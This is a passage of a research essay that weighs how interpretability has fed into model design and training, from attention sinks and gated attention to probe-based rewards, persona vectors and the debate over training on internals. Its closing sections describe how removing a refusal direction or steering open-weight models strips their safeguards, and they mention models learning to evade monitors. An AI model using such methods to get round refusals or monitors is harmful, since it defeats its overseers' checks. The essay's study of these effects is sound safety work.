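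Bereska and Gavves credit this gain to the logit lens and cite CALM among the architectures inspired by induction heads. In the CALM paper, Schuster and colleagues cite neither the logit lens post nor the induction-head paper. They do cite a different interpretability finding, by Geva and colleagues (2022), on saturation events, where the top-ranked token stops changing after some layer. But they say their architecture is closest to a translation system that Elbayad and colleagues published in 2020, and other kinds of network had early exits by 2016.

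CALM therefore fails the test, because researchers already had the design before either finding. Interpretability helped explain why early exit works and suggested one new confidence score, which compares the vectors from successive layers to detect saturation. That score was unreliable. On news summaries with a strict quality limit, the model used all eight layers with this score and saved no time, while a score based on the gap between the two most likely tokens made it 1.41 times as fast. On question answering, the saturation score did slightly better than the gap score, with a speed-up of 1.68 times compared with 1.63.

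Early exit is still mostly a research topic. It usually requires changes to training, and its reductions in computation are harder to achieve when a server processes many users' texts together, because some tokens in the batch still need every layer.

### Attention sinks and StreamingLLM

A head begins by scoring each token it can attend to, with a higher score for a better match. The softmax function then turns the scores x₁, x₂, …, xₙ into weights:

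weight of token i = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ)).

The weights are all positive and add up to one, so the head's output is a weighted average of the information from the tokens.

Softmax cannot give every token a weight of zero, which causes trouble when nothing in the text is relevant. For example, a head that matches closing brackets to opening ones might be given a text of four tokens without any brackets. If every token scores 0, each gets a weight of 25%, and the head adds an average of irrelevant information to the residual stream. Training can produce a workaround in which the head gives the first token a high score, whatever that token is. With scores of 5, 0, 0 and 0, the first token gets 148.4/151.4 = 98% of the weight and the others get 0.66% each. As long as the first token contributes little information of its own, the head then adds almost nothing to the residual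 stream.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, plotted the attention patterns of Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta. Beyond the bottom two layers, the model's attention heads attended heavily to the first token regardless of its meaning. The researchers called such tokens attention sinks. They think sinks form at the beginning because every later token can attend to the first one, while fewer can attend to a token in the middle.

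Sinks matter for long conversations. To avoid repeating work, a model caches intermediate vectors for every token it has processed, and this cache grows until it becomes slow or no longer fits in memory. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits the cache's size but discards the first token, which serves as the sink. In the example above, dropping that token leaves three scores of 0, so each remaining weight jumps from 0.66% to 33%. The head then adds about fifty times as much of each irrelevant token, and similar jumps occur throughout the model.

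When Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with only the latest 1,024 in the cache, its perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model depended on the tokens' position rather than their meaning.

The resulting method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens permanently, along with a moving window of recent ones. It requires no further training and stayed stable over texts of four million tokens. It was up to 22.2 times as fast per token as the only alternative with acceptable quality, which recomputes the whole window for each new token. StreamingLLM still discards all other tokens once they leave the window, so it does not give a model a longer memory.

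The researchers also tried building a sink into the model by training 160-million-parameter models from scratch, one of them with an extra learnable token at the start of every training text. With only that token and the recent window in the cache, this model reached a perplexity of 18.01. An ordinary model reached 18.49 with its first token in the cache and 18.05 with its first four. The two models performed about equally well on seven standard benchmarks, so the dedicated sink simplified streaming without making the model more capable.

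Interpretability deserves credit for StreamingLLM, though trial and error might have led to something similar. Perplexity jumped as soon as the first tokens left the cache, and an engineer could have noticed this and put them back without looking at attention. Evan Miller had also proposed in 2023 adding 1 to the softmax denominator, so that an attention head can give every token a weight near zero. Still, Xiao and colleagues' analysis explained the failure and directly suggested a remedy. They report that several widely used packages for running models, including NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, have adopted StreamingLLM.

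### Gated attention

A gate offers another way for a head to do nothing. It multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token:

gated output = head output × sigmoid(X × W),

where X is the current token's vector, W is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the bracket example, the head could spread its weight evenly over the four tokens, and a gate of 0.01 would remove 99% of the result. It would no longer need a sink.

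In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 variants of attention, most of them with gates. The team, led by Alibaba's Qwen group, ran its main comparison on models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token. MMLU, shown in the table, tests general knowledge.

| Variant | Attention on first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
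|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Separate gate for each entry of each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| Gates that ignore the input | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Gates that cannot fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

One gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters, yet it lowered perplexity more than adding 400 million parameters elsewhere in the model. Gates also made training more stable. In one setting with a high learning rate, which makes larger changes to the weights at each step, training succeeded only with gates. However, the benefit varied between settings. In the longest run, which trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens, gates lowered perplexity only from 6.180 to 6.130.

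Removing the sink explains only part of the improvement. Gates that could not fall below 0.5 left the sink almost intact but achieved nearly half of the best variant's reduction in perplexity (0.126 out of 0.265). Using the same gates for all heads achieved 85% of that reduction, with 30.1% of attention still on the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute much of the gain to non-linearity. Without a gate, a head applies two matrices in succession, which can do no more than a single combined matrix. A gate between them lets the head perform more complex transformations.

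The sink may matter more for long texts. The researchers trained models with and without gates to handle 32,000 tokens, and at that length the two scored almost the same on a long-context test, 79.77 and 79.50. They then extended the limit to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how the models represent position, without retraining. At the new limit, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ungated model 31.65. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models that rely on a sink adapt poorly to the adjustment, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation.

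Interpretability deserves less credit for gated attention than for StreamingLLM, because Qiu and colleagues found the design by systematic trial and used interpretability afterwards to explain it. They studied gating because earlier papers had used gates without isolating their effect, and they chose the best variant by its performance. They then saw that its gates were mostly close to zero and checked whether the attention sink had disappeared.

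*Quantizable Transformers* (2023), which Qiu and colleagues name as the closest previous work, provides an earlier and more direct link between the finding and the design. Bondarenko and colleagues used gates to help attention heads do nothing, aiming to remove extreme activation values that make it hard to compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Their paper passes the test, but its aim was compression, and it did not show the gains in performance and training stability that Qiu and colleagues later found in large language models.

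Major open-weight models have since included such changes. In 2025, Alibaba put the gate into Qwen3-Next, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, which give each head a learned extra term in the softmax denominator. Much like Miller's added 1, this term lets a head give near-zero weight to every token.

### Register tokens and retrieval heads

Image models have a similar problem. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues found that a few tokens had abnormally large activations, typically in uninformative areas such as plain background. The model was using these patches to store information about the whole image, which degraded its information about the patches themselves. The researchers added a few blank tokens, called registers, for the model to use instead. This removed the outliers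 from the patches and improved the models' performance on tasks that depend on local detail, such as marking out objects.

Potts counts registers among the cases in which interpretability improved models, and the test supports him. Darcet and colleagues designed the registers to address the misplaced storage they had already found. Without that finding, someone might still have added spare tokens, but would have had less reason to expect them to help.

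DuoAttention, a 2024 method from the group behind StreamingLLM, applies a similar diagnosis to individual attention heads. Researchers had found that a small share of heads, known as retrieval heads, are mainly responsible for retrieving specific facts from far back in a text. DuoAttention keeps the full cache for those heads and only the first few tokens and a recent window for the others. It therefore saves memory while keeping the distant facts that StreamingLLM discards. DuoAttention also passes the test, because an engineer who did not know that heads differ in this way would have no reason to treat their caches differently, although someone could discover the difference by shrinking the cache of one head at a time and measuring performance.

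### The dispute over scaling laws

Bereska and Gavves cite the Chinchilla study for scaling laws. The study was probably more useful to developers than any of the designs above, so including it considerably changes the assessment of how much interpretability has helped them. But it relied on measurements of loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, and did not examine the models' internals.

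*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) shows how separate the two subjects were at the time. It connects changes inside a network to trends in its loss, and describes the work on induction heads by Olsson and colleagues as the only other known result to do so. If interpretability had produced the scaling laws, such connections would have been common. Chinchilla belongs on the list only under a definition as broad as Potts's.

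### Fundamental improvements or a thin record

Potts argues that sustained study of attention, including attention sinks and outlier values, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". He also cites a 2013 example, in which Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to trace an image classifier's decisions and used it to find a better classifier, and says the list of examples could be very long. He is responding to sceptics who see little sign that interpretability has contributed to progress in data selection, architecture, fine-tuning or efficient inference.

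The history of attention sinks supports Potts's view to some extent. Researchers found an odd pattern inside models, explained it, and within two years had several practical remedies, some of which are now in widely used software and models. But "fundamental" is too strong. StreamingLLM and DuoAttention make existing models more efficient on long texts without improving their reasoning or giving them new knowledge. Gated attention did improve general performance, but Qiu and colleagues found the best version by comparing dozens of alternatives, which is how the sceptics say most progress happens.

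The origins of these findings also matter for judging dual-use effects. Xiao and colleagues wanted to run models on long conversations, and Bondarenko and colleagues wanted to compress models. Their results show that understanding a model's internals can make it more efficient to run, but because efficiency was the goal, they are not capability externalities of safety research. The work on induction heads came mainly from Anthropic, where researchers studied models' internals largely for safety reasons. H3 and Hyena are therefore the clearest examples here of safety-motivated interpretability contributing to capabilities, and leading developers have adopted neither in its original form.

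## Experiments that use internal signals to train models

H3, StreamingLLM and gated attention changed how engineers build or run a model. Newer experiments keep the architecture unchanged and train models on internal signals. These experiments use probes as training tools, so Hobbhahn and Chan's reassurance that probes seldom affect how people train models does not apply to them.

The experiments concern post-training, the stage at which developers turn a text-predicting model into an assistant. Many of their aims, such as reducing false statements and flattery, could count as improving safety or simply as improving the product.

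### How a probe's output becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. The method works well for mathematics and programming, where software can easily check the answer. It is harder to use against hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, because someone has to look up every claim.

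In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes to do most of this checking. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. They relied on earlier findings that a model's activations often contain information that the model does not express in words, including how likely a claim is to be true.

Gemma first answered questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out the factual claims in the answers and checked them by searching the web. The researchers used the results to train two probes on Gemma's activations. One finds the claims in a text, and the other estimates the probability that a claim is false.

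When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma receives a separate prompt asking it to maintain, retract or correct what it wrote. Gemini graded examples of these responses too, and the researchers trained two more probes to predict its grades, one for retractions and one for corrections. During reinforcement learning, these probes took over from Gemini as the main source of reward:

reward = probe score × legibility × relevance.

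The original Gemma model judges legibility and relevance by reading the text.

Suppose the model has given the wrong date for a treaty and tries four corrections. The probe scores them at 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so nobody has to look up the correct date. All four are perfectly legible and relevant, so their scores are also their rewards. A typical algorithm subtracts the average, 0.45, which leaves +0.35, +0.15, −0.15 and −0.35. It then adjusts the weights to make the first two corrections more likely and the last two less likely.

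Prasad and colleagues passed each response through a frozen copy of the original model and applied the reward probes to the copy's activations, not to those of the model they were training. The model in training therefore couldn't raise its reward just by changing its internal representations. It had to write different text, although that text might still produce misleading activations in the copy.

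### Hallucination as a test case

The trained model produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original when it ran with the probes and chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Corrections and retractions contributed 13 points directly. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections and retractions while the model was still writing its answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

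The untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted, so much of the benefit came from using probes while the model ran, and the rest came from training. The system caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. It corrected 22% of those it caught and properly retracted another 36%.

Training did not make the model noticeably better at other tasks. Its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on the other nine benchmarks each changed by at most one point. The model also did not avoid errors by saying less. Without inserted corrections, it made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training.

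Fewer hallucinations make a model safer and more useful. A patient who asks about a drug is safer if the model retracts a wrong dose, and a company would pay for the same improvement. But the experiment offers less help in reducing deception, because a date or a dose is far easier for outsiders to check than a model's intentions.

As a side effect, the method advances AI capabilities more than the result does. If probes can supply a reward with little compute wherever a model's activations track quality, developers can extend reinforcement learning to tasks that software cannot check. Prasad and colleagues propose using the method to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They also propose using it to make models more efficient by shortening their code and reasoning without reducing performance.

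The probes' main added benefit to developers is lower cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, and the researchers estimated that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. A rich developer could already pay for checking with Gemini, and a poorer one would still need a strong model like it to label the examples the probes depend on.

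Gemini also graded the final results. The researchers audited its judgements by hand. But if Gemini consistently mistook a certain kind of false claim for a true one, the probes could learn the same mistake, and the evaluation would count it as a success.

### Tracing behaviour to preference data

Researchers can also use activations to see what a model is likely to learn from a set of training examples before training on it. In preference training, each example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and the model learns to favour responses like the preferred ones. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, studied Dolci, a set of about 260,000 such examples that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built for its Olmo 3 models. The study was possible because Ai2 publishes its data, training recipes and intermediate versions of its models,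 as Ai2 (2026) emphasised in its account of the work. With only the finished weights, the team could not have traced a behaviour back to individual examples.

Developers usually rely on automated grading to build datasets of this size. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that for the earlier OLMo 2, Ai2 collected responses from a pool of 20 language models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade them. Ai2 labeled the highest-scoring response as preferred and a randomly chosen other response as rejected, which produced 378,341 pairs. A model trained on these pairs could learn any habit that GPT-4o tended to score highly. Ai2 knew of some such effects, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes measures to keep the newer models from becoming long-winded through training on Dolci.

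Bhalla and colleagues ran both responses in each pair through a model and used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active in each response. A feature scored +1 if it appeared only in the preferred response, −1 if it appeared only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. They averaged these scores over a group of similar pairs and subtracted the average for the rest of the dataset.

For example, take 1,000 pairs whose prompts present a harmful request as part of a story. Suppose that a feature for refusing appears only in the preferred response in 100 pairs and only in the rejected response in 600. The average is

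(100 − 600)/1,000 = −0.5.

If the average elsewhere is +0.1, the difference is −0.6, which predicts that training will make the model less willing to refuse such requests.

To test their predictions, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and compared its responses before and after training. The predictions for broad groups of features matched the actual changes with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58, partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

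Preference training improved the models' general performance but made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred response goes along with a fictional pretext and the rejected one refuses. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found a similar pattern by ranking the values that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct expressed at successive stages of training. Safety-related values grew stronger during supervised fine-tuning, when the model imitates example answers, and weaker during preference training.

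Bhalla and colleagues then tried to keep the performance gains without the loss of safety. Their most reliable method changed the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × concept score,

where the concept score measures how strongly a response expresses an unwanted behaviour and λ sets the size of the penalty. On models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the improvement in general accuracy. That is a clear safety gain. Reversing the sign rewards the concept, and the researchers used this version to make a model more playful. The same formula could strengthen almost any trait that the data expresses clearly enough.

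Other behaviours were harder to change in isolation. When the researchers targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, related habits like emojis and tables often declined too. They also tried to stop preference training from teaching the model to praise nonsensical physics theories, recognise benchmark questions, and invent links when users asked for help with sensitive topics. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it was incomplete.

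*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* gives another reason for caution. It scored 25,000 of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning examples with several methods, including variants of Goodfire's, then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model. Many broad behaviours came back even when the model trained only on a narrow subject such as coding, so they probably do not depend on a few bad examples. The main exception was refusal, also the behaviour on which Bhalla and colleagues had their clearest success.

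Developers can use tools for debugging data to improve capabilities as well as safety, because the tools can help them look for whatever is lowering a benchmark score. The experiments on Dolci provide more evidence for the safety use, since the best-supported repair restored a safeguard and the general gains came from ordinary preference training.

### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. An automated process can extract one using only a written description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The calculation is the same as for the formality direction.

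A developer can use such a vector to filter data by running training examples through the model and removing those with unusually high readings for the trait. A less intuitive use is preventative steering, in which the developer adds, for example, the sycophancy vector to the model's activations during training to stop the model from learning sycophancy.

Suppose a model's reading for sycophancy is 1 and the training examples would normally raise it to 3 by changing the weights. If the developer adds the extra 2 by steering throughout training, the activations already suit the examples, so training changes the weights little in that direction. Once the steering stops, the reading returns to about 1. In practice, steering prevents only part of the increase.

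In earlier tests, preventative steering had preserved general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues checked whether it also preserved models' refusals of harmful requests. They trained three open-weight models on examples of hallucination or sycophancy, with steering at different strengths. Without steering, the models displayed the trained trait in 89% to 100% of evaluations. The table shows how often they displayed it with the strongest steering, along with the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench test.

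| Model | Trait | Trait displayed with steering | Harmful requests that succeed without steering | Harmful requests that succeed with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
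| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

Steering against hallucination changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on false answers had made the models less likely to refuse, and that steering mostly counteracted this. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. For Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench results did not change, but compliance with unsafe prompts on another test rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points as the strength of steering changed, so a developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed these effects.

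Preventative steering produced an uneven safety gain and no clear capability gain. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise. Other researchers have since built steering into reinforcement learning. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering to vary the responses a model tries, so that the model learns a lasting change in behaviour and no longer needs the steering vector.

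### Splitting a training update into parts

In February 2026, Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, proposed a more ambitious use of the same tools in the company's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He uses "intentional design" to mean looking at what each training example would teach a model and choosing which of those lessons it learns. He gives the example of texts in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many of them improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time.

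To see the separate lessons, a researcher starts with backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each part of a network should change to fit an example better. At a given layer, this yields a vector g, the change in activations that would make the text more likely. A sparse autoencoder supplies a direction f and a strength a for each feature, and the feature's share of the update is

share = a × (f · g).

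Suppose that g = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and that three features, for arithmetic, pirate speech and encouraging language, lie along the three axes with strengths of 2, 3 and 1. Their shares are

2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for arithmetic,

3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for pirate speech, and

1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for encouragement.

More than 60% of the total would strengthen pirate speech. The researcher could try to prevent this by setting the second entry of g to zero, which leaves (0.4, 0, 0.1).

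McGrath says simple deletion of this kind fails. The training text is still full of pirate words, so learning the style still helps the model fit the text, and the model eventually develops another way to represent the style internally. He concludes that a successful method must not work against backpropagation. Preventative steering, one of the methods he cites as inspiration, removes the pressure to learn a trait instead of trying to block the learning. He says algorithms exist for selecting parts of an update, but the essay does not show one applied to the pirate example.

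McGrath expects intentional design to let models learn from far fewer examples by following feedback in ordinary language, which would be a capability gain. He also expects it to let people align the training process with their intentions, which would be a safety gain. This resembles the argument that alignment and capabilities share one tech tree, but McGrath is forecasting the effects of a technology he is trying to build.

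### The dispute over training on internals

The essay drew criticism on LessWrong, where some members call training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". They want to reserve these tools for testing models. If developers reward a model when a probe classifies it as honest, the model may become honest, or its dishonesty may change into a form that the probe doesn't detect, and the probe's output would be the same in both cases.

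One critic argued that developers who train on a model's behaviour can still look for problems in its written reasoning, and those who train on the reasoning can still examine the activations. Once they train on the activations, they have nothing left to check. The critic also expected companies to adopt any useful technique unless somebody had already proved it harmful, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on those who object.

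Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defends the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He points out that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow measures of behaviour but forbid internal ones. Internal measures may also capture what behaviour can't show, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew someone was watching. He doesn't know whether using them to train the most advanced models would do more good than harm, and he wants experiments to test this.

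Nanda also argues that a probe only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn, because training tends to find the easiest way to increase the reward. In Goodfire's experiment, correcting a false date may have been easier than finding one that the frozen copy would not flag. Nanda is more worried about some versions of the technique, especially those that keep retraining the probe as the model changes.

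Nanda suspects that using internal signals purely to improve capabilities may damage safety tools less than using them to make models safer. Training a model to write tidier code does not teach it to evade a lie detector, while penalising signs of deception might. He offers this as speculation, and it concerns only the accuracy of the tools, not the other risks of a more capable model.

Experiments do not yet settle how reliable readings of internal signals remain after those signals are used in training, and the outcome seems to depend on the method. Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes chose successful corrections about equally often using activations from the trained model or from the frozen copy, though they compared the two in only one run. They acknowledge that more training might change the result, and that earlier work raised the concern that models learn to evade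 monitors. After Bhalla and colleagues trained models with one form of steering, the refusal vector they had used became less effective.

Hallucination is also a favourable test because Gemini could look up the facts and confirm that the model had improved. Researchers would have no comparable reference for deception. If a probe detected less deception as training went on, they would need some other way to find out whether the model had become more honest, and critics fear that the training would have compromised that method too.

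McGrath accepts that this is a problem. He proposes that developers use one set of interpretability tools for training and reserve another for testing. The training tools would have to use little compute because they run constantly, while the testing tools could be slower and more thorough, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. He concedes that the plan is hypothetical and that many current tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts. If training made those assumptions less accurate, the reserved tools could fail along with the others.

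Nanda questions how much there is to protect, because he does not trust any existing lie detector and considers it unproven that interpretability will work as a final test. This weakens the critics' claim about present harm more than their claim about future harm, since a developer who trains on internals now might prevent a good test from ever becoming available. Researchers could resolve the disagreement by planting a behaviour they can verify independently, training the model with one kind of tool, and checking it with very different ones.

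### The objection to selling the method

Some critics objected more to Goodfire's customers than to its research. They feared that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, would pay Goodfire to help them train on internals. One asked how else Goodfire could earn enough to justify investors' $1.25 billion valuation.

Nanda thought this would be a poor business plan because there are only about five possible customers, and a frontier developer that wanted the method could work it out itself. He doubted that such a developer would pay more than about $25 million, and thought companies that fine-tune open-weight models were more likely buyers. The critic who had raised the issue was relieved, but said they would all have to see who the customers turned out to be.

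McGrath also told critics that frontier developers were unlikely to be major customers. He said he would endorse the technique for their training runs only if researchers found a strong solution for keeping a valid test. In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, he and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, agreed that the methods were immature and probably should not yet be used on frontier models. But McGrath would not promise to turn frontier developers away, because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools or a training method that had passed strict tests.

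Goodfire has published its hallucination method, so a promise about customers would offer limited protection. Nanda expected the engineering work to deter frontier developers unless the gains were large. A commenter disagreed and thought that adding a probe to an existing training system would take a few days at most.

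## Experiments on weakening refusals

Unlike training on internals, changing a finished open-weight model doesn't require control over the training process, only the public weights. Refusals are an obvious target because they are usually the only safeguard left when someone runs the model on their own computer.

### One direction in thirteen models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models from Alibaba, Google, Meta and 01.AI, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a direction in its internal activations on which refusal largely depended. Removing this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, when Gemma 7B was asked for three health benefits of yoga with the direction strengthened,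 it replied that it could not help because yoga might be dangerous.

The researchers could also make the loss of refusal permanent. On 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test, three unmodified Qwen models complied with 7% to 9.5%, while the altered versions complied with 78% to 84%. For the two smaller Qwen models, the alteration worked as well as the best rival attack, which searches for a new wording for every request. Three Llama-2 models were more resistant. Their altered versions complied with 4% to 23% of requests when the test included Meta's default safety instructions, and 61% to 80% when it didn't. Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to include those instructions.

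The change had little effect on general ability. The table shows scores for the largest model in each family before and after the change. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
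| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

Only scores on TruthfulQA fell consistently. Some of its questions are about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which a chat model might normally refuse to discuss or hedge on, so weakening refusals could plausibly affect the answers.

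These results suggest that refusal training was shallow, teaching the models to decline certain requests while leaving the knowledge and skills needed to answer them almost untouched. If caution had been part of how the models generally handled dangerous subjects, removing one direction among thousands should have done more damage or had less effect on refusals.

The same direction also helped explain an older attack, in which adding a string of apparent nonsense to the end of a request stops a model from refusing. In the smallest Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues found that such a string shifted the focus of important attention heads away from the harmful part of the request, which suppressed the refusal direction. They tested this on only one model and one string. They were also unsure whether the direction represents refusal itself or a concept such as harm or danger.

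### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later used a more precise search on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They found several directions that control refusal independently of one another, and whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal.

This better understanding had both offensive and defensive uses. Removing a direction found by the newer search lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 40% less than removing one found by the earlier method. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 with the newer method and to 52.8 with the earlier one. When the researchers strengthened refusal instead, models using the newer directions refused more harmful requests than those using the earlier ones, at any given rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests.

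Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied refusals for reasons besides safety, such as when a request is incomplete or asks for something the model cannot do. They compared directions for 11 sets of requests. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

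Strengthening any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often a model refused. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. A single direction can therefore be enough for someone who only wants to remove a safeguard, even if it doesn't describe refusal well.

*Fool's Gold* (2026) notes that careless attempts to find a refusal direction can fail, and that people have turned to more elaborate methods because newer models are more complex. So the single-direction account was too simple, but correcting it has not by itself made open-weight models safer.

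### Harmless steering that weakens refusals

A developer who steers a model for an ordinary commercial reason may weaken its refusals by accident and not notice. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested this by steering models in random directions, which should have no particular meaning. Without steering, the models complied with none of the 100 harmful requests in the benchmark. Random steering raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request.

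The main experiment steered Llama-3.1-8B weakly enough that it lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MMLU, but the model still complied with an average of 4.6% of harmful requests across 1,000 random directions. The compliance rate was 13% for fraud and deception but 0.1% for sexual content. An automated judge classified the responses and counted incoherent ones as safe. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of its judgments that a response was harmful.

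Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder was no safer. Across the full benchmark, the 1,000 features tested also produced an average compliance rate of 4.6%, and 817 of them led to a harmful answer to at least one request. The worst feature led to harmful answers to 35 of the 100 requests, although its label concerned verbs that express possibility. The paper gives two conflicting figures, 353 and 668, for the number of features that led to harmful answers to at least five requests.

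A feature that undermined one refusal often had no effect on another, so a developer cannot show that a steering vector is safe by testing it on a few harmful requests. In one demonstration, Korznikov and colleagues used a company's public steering service to strengthen a feature for brand identity. The model wrote a disclaimer, followed by the scam email it would normally have refused to write.

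The researchers also turned the effect into a deliberate attack, which on average raised compliance to about four times the rate under random steering. Compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4% for Falcon3-7B, but for Qwen2.5-32B the attack did worse than random steering. An attacker needs only to steer the model and see its answers, so a company that offers steering to its customers could expose a model to the attack even if it keeps the weights private.

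Random directions are a useful test, but few developers would steer with one. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered models with two more realistic aims: to make them refuse fewer harmless requests, and to make them answer in JSON, a format that software can read easily. They tested three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench.

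Steering for compliance had the larger effect. It raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B answered from 2% (8 of 400) to 38.5% (154). The model's refusals of harmless requests fell only from 2% to zero, far too small a benefit to justify the increase in harmful answers. The benefit was larger for Gemma-7B, whose refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%. The researchers built the compliance vector by contrasting refusals with helpful answers, so it is not very surprising that it also weakened refusals of harmful requests.

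The JSON result is stronger evidence that steering can weaken refusals by accident, because a file format has no obvious connection with safety. Steering raised Llama-2-7B's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, and its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. When Xiong and colleagues combined the steering with an automated jailbreak, which keeps rewording a request until the model complies, the success rate rose from 77% to 88.75%. Two other jailbreaks also worked better, but the researchers tried them on only 50 requests, so an increase from 10% to 14% meant two more harmful answers.

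Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering mostly affects the first few words of a response. A model that begins with an apology usually continues to refuse, while one that begins with a direct answer or an opening bracket tends to keep answering. They found that steering changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most, especially on harmful requests, and moved the activations for harmful requests closer to those for harmless ones. This explanation fits the idea that refusal training is shallow, since it implies that much of a model's caution depends on how the answer starts.

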